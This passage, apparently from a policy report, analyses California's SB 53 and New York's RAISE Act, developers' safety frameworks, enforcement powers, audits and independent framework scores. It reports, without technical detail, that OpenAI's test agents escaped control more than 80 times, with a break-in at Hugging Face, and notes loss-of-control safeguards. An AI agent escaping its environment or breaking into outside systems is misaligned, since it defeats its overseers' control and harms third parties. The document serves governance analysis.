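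Anthropic made a much larger change the same month. On 24 February 2026, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to holding back more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic said it made the change because earlier versions had tried to do both at once and because the capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. The separation suggests that Anthropic now saw a pause as a measure for the industry rather than for one company.

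Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that SB 53 ensures that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". It abandoned this one publicly, but probably not because of the law. The commitment was in the voluntary policy, so unless the compliance framework contained a matching promise, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish or justify the change. Even if the framework did contain one, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version with its reasons.

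OpenAI's new document had a less visible effect. OpenAI said it wrote the document to explain how it meets its legal obligations, which use different definitions from its own policy. The document is broader than the policy in some respects, but its rules for a model that is dangerously good at hacking are looser.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
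|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Related abilities are mostly topics for research | Three risk tiers, mostly "exploratory" |
| Model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks | Security controls, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | "Appropriate" mitigations that reduce risk to acceptable levels |
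| Model can attack many well-defended systems without human help | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt; no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

The new document has no equivalent of the clause at the center of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If OpenAI released a similar model today, the Midas Project would have to argue that the company's mitigations were not "appropriate" or that the Preparedness Framework was still legally binding. Both arguments are weaker than the one it had in February.

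The promise to halt development became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI explained a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The company referred to the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the table's last row and said it had used the pause to strengthen and test the security of its research environments. Continuing to train a model that had reached the threshold would have broken the Preparedness Framework, but probably not the document that binds OpenAI under SB 53. The company was also rewriting its safety rules that month because its agents had escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

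A developer can also lower its safeguards without amending its framework, if the framework already allows it. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI reduce its requirements when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. A developer that put the same clause in its binding framework could relax its safeguards under those conditions and still comply.

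## Who can check compliance, and what can they demand?

Only the attorneys general of California and New York can seek penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act when a developer violates its framework. They can demand most of the records they would need for such a case, but in practice someone usually has to give them a reason to investigate. The agencies that receive developers' reports have less power, since neither act lets them inspect a company, order a test or reject an assessment as inadequate.

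| Office | What developers or their staff send it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Whistleblower reports | Sue for penalties and use general investigative powers |
| Cal OES | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Review incident reports, pass them on and publish yearly totals |
| California Department of Technology | Nothing | Recommend changes to the definitions |
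| New York attorney general | Nothing directly, but the DFS office may forward reports | Sue for penalties and use general investigative powers |
| DFS office | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and disclosure statements | Make rules, charge developers for its costs and fine those that do not register |

### What the agencies can do

Cal OES mostly collects documents. AGORA's copy of SB 53 requires the agency to review developers' incident reports but not their internal-use summaries. The agency also cannot demand the full assessment behind a summary, so if Fenwick AI sent two vague paragraphs every quarter, Cal OES could ask for more but not require it. New York's act has the same omission, though the DFS office could probably fix this by rule, because it is allowed to add reporting requirements.

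The DFS office also controls registration. Under the New York State Senate's text, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded company must name only those who own at least half. Each developer also names three people officials can contact.

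This resembles a license, but the act gives the office no power to refuse a statement because a developer's safety work is poor. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and DFS might try to use that phrase to ask about risk assessments. A developer could fairly object, because everything the act lists for the statement concerns identity, ownership and contacts.

Registered developers pay for the office in "pro rata shares", but the RAISE Act does not specify whether those shares are equal or depend on company size. SB 53 has no such funding for Cal OES.

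After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or correct a false one, and collect any unpaid share of the costs. The office cannot fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and has to persuade the attorney general to sue instead.

### Penalties

Suppose that in 2027 Fenwick releases a model without a transparency report, misses an internal-use summary and skips a test its framework promised. California could seek up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million in total. New York could seek up to $7 million, because its cap is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Neither act gives credit for a penalty paid in the other state.

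Neither act defines "violation", which could matter more than the penalty caps. If Fenwick promised to check its agents' logs every month and skipped a year, a court might count one violation or twelve. In New York, counting twelve would raise the maximum penalty from $1 million to $34 million. The amount also depends on severity, so the penalty for twelve small lapses would be far below that maximum.

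Both acts provide only monetary remedies. A court applying SB 53 alone could penalize Fenwick for skipping a test but has no clear power to make the company run it. Older laws fill this gap. California's Unfair Competition Law allows court orders against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law allows them against repeated or persistent illegality. Both acts preserve duties and remedies under other laws.

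Only the attorney general can recover SB 53's own penalties, but others might be able to sue over violations under California's Unfair Competition Law. California courts let plaintiffs treat a breach of another statute as the "unlawful" practice, and in *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998) the state's supreme court allowed this for a ban on selling tobacco to minors that private plaintiffs could not enforce directly. District attorneys can bring these cases, as can anyone who lost money or property through the practice. A company hacked by a model could therefore try to sue the developer for ignoring its own framework. The developer would argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general, and no court has decided the question. New York's act expressly creates no private right to sue over violations.

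### What evidence would an enforcer have?

Suppose Fenwick's framework promises a month-long laboratory trial before each release, and the company quietly skips it. The first evidence would be Fenwick's own publications, because anyone can compare a framework with a transparency report, as the Midas Project did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Readers could spot the omission if the report described only a written exam, but not if it stated only that Fenwick "assessed biological risk under its framework".

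The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, so redacted passages can in principle be recovered. But neither act gives an agency the right to inspect that text on request. The duty to keep records covers only that text, so Fenwick need not keep its test data, its emails or the laboratory's invoices until it expects a lawsuit, when the ordinary rules on preserving evidence begin to apply.

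The internal-use summaries would help only with risks from internal use. California's attorney general may have trouble getting them from Cal OES because of the need-to-know rule, but could ask the developer for its copies.

The California attorney general's best tool is the investigative subpoena, a power much older than SB 53. Sections 11180 and following of the state's Government Code let the head of a state department subpoena documents and witnesses while investigating possible violations. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court accepted that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or simply to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. New York's attorney general has subpoena powers under section 63(12) of that state's Executive Law.

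The state could subpoena Fenwick's contract with the laboratory, the list of participants and the raw results. If none of these exist, the state has nearly proved its case. The records might instead show a real but badly designed trial, with six participants and no comparison group. This would embarrass Fenwick, but if the framework promised only "a trial with novices", the attorney general would have no clear violation to penalize.

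Checking compliance also requires staff. *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Reuters, February 2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability program. His office was then investigating xAI over nonconsensual sexual images, so the program will presumably have to divide its attention between frontier safety and other harms.

### Whistleblowers

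Fenwick's staff would know about the canceled trial long before any official did. SB 53 adds protection for a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A biosecurity tester at Fenwick would qualify, but a sales engineer who overheard the testers complaining probably would not, nor would an outside contractor.

Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground does not require a violation. If Fenwick had promised only a short exam in its framework, and the tester had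 good reason to think the exam was missing a serious danger, the tester could report that danger even though the company had kept its promise.

Workers who are not covered employees under SB 53 still have some protection. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, protects workers who report suspected violations of law, and SB 53 confirms that this includes their reports of SB 53 violations. The sales engineer could therefore safely report that Fenwick had skipped a promised trial, but reporting a danger that broke no law would be much riskier.

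A covered employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report contributed to the employer's action against them. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Employees who win can recover their legal fees. A court can also issue a temporary order while the case continues.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give each person who makes a report monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director the report accuses. From 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report, with anonymized totals, on the disclosures the office has reviewed.

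Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The complaint about eligibility is strong, because at a company where thousands of people build and run the models, only a few may handle risk as part of their job. But "illusion" goes too far, because the right to report a danger that breaks no law is valuable to the people most likely to notice a bad assessment.

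The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report a suspected violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This general law covers more people than SB 53's whistleblower provisions do. The main thing it lacks is SB 53's anonymous reporting channel.

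### California's case against OpenAI

The first large investigation to test these powers followed the break-in at Hugging Face. California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It describes a formal investigation of the incident and broader monitoring of the AI industry's compliance with "California laws". Bonta sued on 16 November.

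The suit relies on older law. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a whole community shares, and a court can order the defendant to abate, or end, it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants orders to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants.

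Bonta had good reasons to choose these laws. They allow court orders, which SB 53 does not clearly do. They also let the state argue that OpenAI's testing was unsafe without first tying the conduct to a promise in a framework or a category of critical safety incident. SB 53 could still matter, because violating it might count as an "unlawful" practice, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". But a ruling for the state on nuisance would not settle what SB 53 requires of an assessment.

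The $2,500 figure is far smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents and held both defendants liable for all of them, the total would be $400,000. When a company misleads the public, a court can count each misleading communication as a violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of a very large number of misleading communications.

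The investigation has already produced information that had not become public under SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Nobody outside the state and the company can yet judge how serious the others were. Losing control of an agent for a few seconds inside a sealed test environment would be much less serious than an attack on an outside system.

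A company can resist a subpoena until a judge orders it to comply. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to one with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A lawsuit gives the state further means of getting evidence, including sworn testimony from engineers and managers.

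That testimony matters partly because accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's published account says the company's own monitoring raised an alert. The difference affects judgments about how well OpenAI was watching its agents and when any reporting deadline under SB 53 would have started.

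In his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. No court has ruled on these allegations. According to Xinhua, OpenAI says it is tightening internet access and adding monitoring, and that the July incident did not affect its customers' data or its services.

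### How New York's financial regulator judges a risk assessment

New York put its office inside DFS, which has enforced risk assessment requirements under its cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR 500, since 2017. The rule applies to banks, insurers and other financial companies. Section 500.9 requires each company to carry out a periodic risk assessment of its information systems that is "sufficient to inform the design of the cybersecurity program". The company must follow written procedures that include criteria for evaluating the threats it identifies and for judging whether its existing controls are adequate. Every year it must also certify its compliance to the department or, since a 2023 amendment, acknowledge where it fell short.

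DFS can enforce the requirement that an assessment be "sufficient" to inform the design of a company's security program. An assessment that overlooks the systems where a company keeps its most sensitive data cannot inform the design of a program to protect them, even if the company followed its own procedure faithfully. DFS has applied the rule in two consent orders, settlements that set out the department's findings.

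In March 2021 Residential Mortgage Services, a lender based in Maine, agreed to pay $1.5 million after DFS examiners discovered a 2019 breach that it had never reported. An intruder had got into the email account of an employee who handled mortgage applicants' private data, and the company had not worked out whose data the intruder could see. DFS also found that the company had no comprehensive cybersecurity risk assessment.

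In October 2022, the vision insurer EyeMed Vision Care agreed to pay $4.5 million. Two years earlier, an intruder had used a phishing attack to get into a mailbox containing more than six years of customers' data. Nine employees shared one login for the mailbox, which lacked multi-factor authentication. DFS found that EyeMed had not conducted an adequate risk assessment, and that its yearly certifications of compliance were therefore improper.

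Both companies broke several parts of the rule, so we can't tell how much of either sum was for the assessment. Both cases also followed a breach, by which time it was easy to see which risk the company should have examined. They are better evidence that DFS will call an assessment inadequate after something goes wrong than that it can recognize a weak one beforehand.

DFS could not simply repeat this under the RAISE Act. In the Residential Mortgage case, it found the breach during a routine examination and settled the case itself. The RAISE Act gives DFS's office no power to examine AI developers and leaves framework cases to the attorney general. More fundamentally, the act has no equivalent of "sufficient", so a Fenwick assessment that missed the most dangerous use of a model could still be what Fenwick had promised.

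The office could, however, borrow the cybersecurity rule's yearly certification and have developers certify that they have followed their own frameworks. That would be a reporting requirement, which the office may consider adding. Somebody at Fenwick would then have to check before signing, and a careless false certificate would expose the company to a penalty for a misleading statement about its compliance. The certificate would be improper only if Fenwick had broken its own framework, whereas EyeMed's were improper because its assessment was inadequate by an outside standard.

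### How detailed should a framework be?

An official can check a promise only if it is specific. If a developer writes, "Before each release, we run a laboratory trial with at least 40 novices, and the safety board reviews the results," an investigator can look for the number of participants, the date of the trial and the minutes of the board's review.

In their study for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as an early decision that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They would keep SB 53's "trust but verify" bargain. They want stronger evaluation, and they want California to get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

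Verification is still weak in California, because the Office of Emergency Services can verify very little and the attorney general needs a subpoena. No California agency can set a rule for how detailed a framework must be. Attorney General Rob Bonta could announce what his office considers a compliant framework, but a court would not have to agree. New York's Department of Financial Services may in practice decide that question first, since any rule it wrote on the phrase "in detail" in New York's law would also shape a framework that a company publishes for both states.

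The study may have more influence than most because one of its writers, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the 2025 report behind SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic.

### What would outside verification add?

An outside verifier could see a developer's records before anyone suspected a violation. How much this would help depends on what the verifier checks. An auditor who compares Fenwick's records with its framework would notice the missing trial. One who tests the model independently might also find that a trial Fenwick did run had underestimated the danger. Only independent testing can show that an assessment was poor even though it followed the framework.

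Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits by qualified professionals from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). A yearly audit would review some decisions many months after the developer made them. If Fenwick released a model in February and the auditors arrived in December, customers would have been using it for ten months.

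California has begun by regulating the auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that Governor Newsom signed laws in September 2026 creating a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that the governor's office called them the first US standards for independent AI audits. SB 813 is voluntary for developers, despite the CBS headline. Kalkar and colleagues explain that an organization can earn a state designation by demonstrating its expertise, independence and methods. The companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register by 2029.

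Other proposals would make verification compulsory. Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, organizations licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess large developers every six months. In California, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, AB 1, on 7 December. Its co-sponsors are Encode, which also sponsored SB 53, and the Secure AI Project (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would put outside safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

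Voluntary audits may start sooner. The White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under the accord that AI leaders signed with President Trump in September (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist. Neither state can enforce the accord, but a developer that falsely claimed to have been audited could be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

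Auditors who work inside a company can see a model before its release, which solves the problem of timing. Their independence is harder to secure. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing findings already threaten that arrangement. They describe a longer history of developers limiting what evaluators can see and leaving them very little time. Evaluators whom the developer chooses and pays also have an obvious reason to avoid offending it. (Kalkar and colleagues have an interest of their own, since several of them work for organizations that promote or carry out independent evaluation.)

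Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions the evaluator tested, and that a new version needs a fresh review. This is sensible because further training can give a model new abilities, but it makes verification expensive for companies that update their models every few weeks. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat the whole evaluation after a large jump in ability and only the most relevant tests after a small one. Someone other than the developer should then decide which updates are small.

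In August 2026, OpenAI asked for a different change to SB 53, one that would require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). SB 53 currently leaves such monitoring to developers' own frameworks. The change would not by itself let anyone outside the company see the results.

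OpenAI said its improvements had required "substantial engineering work" and a meaningful amount of computing power, and had delayed research. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could act as a "moat" that protects established companies from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards may still be needed. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot".

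The moat objection is weak as long as the new duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It would be stronger under a law that covered smaller companies, and the ASSURE Act would cover more companies than SB 53 does. Lawmakers could charge fees according to revenue, or give a small developer a simpler review until one of its models crossed a capability threshold.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That pace is a good reason not to write a particular biology test into a statute, but it is a much weaker objection to outside verification, since a verifier can change its tests as the models change. Finding enough qualified people who don't depend on the companies they check is a harder problem.

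## How thorough are the published frameworks and assessments?

Independent reviewers have given the published frameworks low marks. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies risk management, gave the best framework of 2025 about a third of the available points. No company earned better than a C+ overall in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Both organizations measured companies against good practice, which is a much higher standard than SB 53 or the RAISE Act sets.

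### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Safety frameworks are older than the laws that now require them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have since published frameworks. CSIS concludes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored this practice.

SaferAI scored the same twelve companies in a study first published in December 2025. They include the five usually named as covered by the laws: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The others are Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, the Emirati company G42 and South Korea's Naver. Six more, including Mistral, had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so.

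SaferAI used 65 criteria, as it had in an earlier round covered by Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). It adapted them from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four dimensions of equal weight:

- Risk identification: how the company finds out what could go wrong.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that a model has reached that level.
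- Risk treatment: which safeguards it uses, and what evidence it has that they work.
- Risk governance: who makes the decisions, and who can challenge them.

Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% (the framework does not mention the practice) to 100% (the highest possible standard). A framework scores higher for saying "we will" than "we may". One criterion is whether a company has described the most harm it is willing to accept. Meta scored 75% because it lists the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to "severe harm" without defining it.

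The table gives the results for the five leading developers. The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best provision from any of the twelve on each criterion.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI | Median of all twelve | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 21% | 20% | 16% | 18% | 54% |
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 23% | 22% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
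| Analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 27% | 21% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 20% | 27% | 5% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 15% | 12% | 16% | 20% | 75% |

Cohere came last with 8%. G42 came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework, as the study discloses.

### Where the frameworks are weakest

Even the best company performance is weaker in analysis and evaluation than in any other area. None of the twelve companies states the risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines how much damage counts as severe harm, but not how likely that harm would have to be before OpenAI held back a model. No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards either, such as letting through fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them.

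The companies also commit to very little work on finding dangers that nobody has identified yet. Nine of the twelve scored zero on this and the rest scored at most 10%. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used to do better. An early version set up a workstream to look for new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete.

Within risk treatment, companies scored lowest on measures against loss of control, with a median of 6%. Their frameworks tend to describe research that they hope will produce such measures. All twelve companies scored zero on another criterion because none promised to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference.

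A company could score 75% on governance by copying good practices its peers already use, but the median score is 20%. Only Anthropic clearly had an executive responsible for overseeing the framework, and only G42 had a dedicated risk committee of managers. SaferAI suggests that companies have failed to adopt known governance methods, whereas good methods for quantifying risk from frontier models may not exist yet. This distinction is plausible, and it makes low governance scores harder to excuse than low scores on risk quantification.

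Two companies made their frameworks less specific while SaferAI was studying them. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that might review its decisions, and replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and changed this to "may notify". xAI also dropped specific capability thresholds that had appeared in a draft. Its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

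### What the scores can't show

SaferAI scored only what companies wrote, so a company that tests its models carefully would still score badly if it published little. Detailed promises would earn a good score even if the company ignored them. SaferAI included system cards and research papers in its first round, in 2024, but later left them out because some companies publish far more than others.

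The criteria also give more credit for having a process than for its quality. SaferAI acknowledges that a company could define a capability threshold clearly but set it too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little because the scores depend on a few people's judgment. One or two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one from 25% to 50% would raise a company's total by about 0.4 points. Two or three such changes could put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

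The two highest scores belong to documents that probably don't bind their companies under SB 53. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it considered more comprehensive than the company's new compliance framework. It scored OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework before OpenAI had written a separate document for the law. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the percentages above describe the frameworks of 2025.

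### A second opinion

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For its July 2026 index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Two of the index's six domains are relevant here. Safety Frameworks covers what companies have promised, and Risk Assessment covers the testing they did on their leading models.

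| | SaferAI, frameworks of 2025 | Institute, Safety Frameworks | Institute, Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | D- |

The clearest disagreement is over Google DeepMind, which SaferAI rates slightly below Meta and the institute rates above Meta. SaferAI attributes such differences to its narrow focus on written commitments. Meta describes in more detail how a model could cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's wording leaves the company more discretion.

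That explains the gap in Risk Assessment but not the smaller one in Safety Frameworks. There, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but the panel chose its own weights and graded later versions of the documents. Reviewers credited Google DeepMind for tying its security measures to levels defined by the research organization RAND, and faulted Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks. A reader who cares most about biological weapons could reasonably prefer the panel's ranking.

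The leaders' B- in one assessment and 34% in the other are not directly comparable, because the first is a panel's letter grade and the second is a percentage score on a deliberately demanding checklist. The two assessments largely agree on the specific faults. The institute's reviewers also found that thresholds are rarely quantitative and that independent oversight is weak.

The institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks grades, so those grades are only partly independent of SaferAI's. Its Risk Assessment grades are more independent. But the institute has views of its own. One of its indicators, in a different domain, is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53.

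Anthropic had the best score in every domain in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). By July 2026 OpenAI led in Risk Assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and had more outside testing, although its overall grade had fallen from C+ to C. The panel was more worried by its finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) read this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

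### Capability thresholds at three companies

Both states require a framework to cover how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds. The policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in force in late 2025 show how much these definitions and assessments can vary. Each row below paraphrases one threshold for weapons and one for AI systems that speed up AI research.

| | Weapons | AI research |
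|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
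| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Gives people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios" that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Makes AI progress accelerate substantially "from historical rates" |

OpenAI's threshold for AI research is the easiest to check because it specifies a speed and a baseline. The previous version of Google DeepMind's framework similarly gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The company removed that figure in version 3.0, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates to 22 September 2025.

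The baseline matters for weapons too. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, so its baseline stays fixed as other models improve. Google DeepMind compares its models with "widely available" ones. If a rival released a model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen, a Google model with the same skill would add little by comparison and might not reach the threshold. Meta's threshold has the same problem because it applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat.

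A moving baseline fits poorly with the statutes, because their exclusion for publicly accessible information does not cover information available only from other foundation models. A threshold that discounts what rivals' models can do might therefore miss a model that poses a catastrophic risk as the acts define it. A developer could reply that the acts let it choose its own thresholds, and a court might well agree.

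All three descriptions very likely satisfy California's law, which requires only that a developer describe how it "approaches" the matter. A reader can tell which abilities each company is looking for and roughly how dangerous a model must be to cross the company's threshold.

New York's "in detail" requirement is harder to meet. A detailed account of how a company handles its thresholds would arguably include the tests it uses, how often it runs them and what result counts as crossing one. SaferAI gave only Anthropic's 2025 policy, out of the twelve, full marks for specifying when to repeat evaluations, based on both elapsed time and growth in training compute. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how its testers try to draw out a model's full abilities.

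OpenAI's framework does not give the test scores that count as a warning. The scores for hacking, which GPT-5.3-Codex passed in February 2026, appear in system cards instead. If the scores are not part of the framework, OpenAI can probably raise them without publishing a modified framework or justifying the change. New York could prevent that by treating the scores as part of a detailed description.

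Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording would be the most vulnerable of the three. The company did not define severe harm, and it described its levels for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". In July 2026, the institute credited the company's framework with covering manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, but still recommended measurable thresholds. It gave similar advice to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

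Anthropic and OpenAI now have separate compliance documents, and a court would start with those. OpenAI's California document keeps recognizable thresholds for hacking, so it should meet the state's requirement to describe how the company "approaches" the risk. Its tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory. They may accurately reflect the state of the science, but they do little to meet New York's requirement to describe how the company "handles" the risk.

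Anthropic says its compliance framework has a tiered system for evaluating models in each risk category. This is enough for California. In New York, the framework would need to clearly describe the ability each tier covers and the test for it, preferably with a schedule like the one in the 2025 policy.

Anthropic's voluntary policy originally matched each capability level with the safeguards that Anthropic would need before going further, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and relies heavily on risk reports, with a procedure for external review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had promised to make a good argument for each decision but that "they decide what is a good argument".

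That criticism is fair on enforceability, because an investigator can check a company against a threshold. But a full report that outsiders review could still reveal more about a model than a threshold that the company itself declares crossed or not, and a specialist can learn more from the report's reasoning.

### Checking a system card against the law

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish the four summaries listed in the first column below. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published five weeks after SB 53 took effect, is a useful example because the dispute over that model led critics to read it closely.

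| Required summary | What the card covers | What an outsider can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | Three hacking benchmarks, including simulated network attacks, and indirect evidence on long-range autonomy | Whether OpenAI ran other tests and left them out |
| Results | The model passed the indicator levels on all three benchmarks and completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks | The raw records, and how hard the testers pushed the model |
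| Third parties | Tests by Irregular and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The terms of access, and how free the testers were to publish |
| Other steps | Safeguards for a model with a High rating, and OpenAI's reason for treating those against misalignment as unnecessary | Whether the safeguards work as well as OpenAI believes |

The card very likely meets all four requirements for cybersecurity, the risk at the center of the dispute. The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework largely because the card was so informative.

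Outsiders can compare such a card with the framework, as the Midas Project did, or with the card for the previous model. They can also ask the outside testers whether the card summarizes their work accurately, and run public benchmarks on the released model.

Repeating the developer's own results is much harder. Leading developers test versions of their models trained to comply with any request, because a refusal would hide what the model can do, but the public gets a version with safeguards. If an outsider's hacking score is lower than the developer's, the safeguards may be the reason. A higher score may mean that the developer tested poorly or that the outsider used better software around the model.

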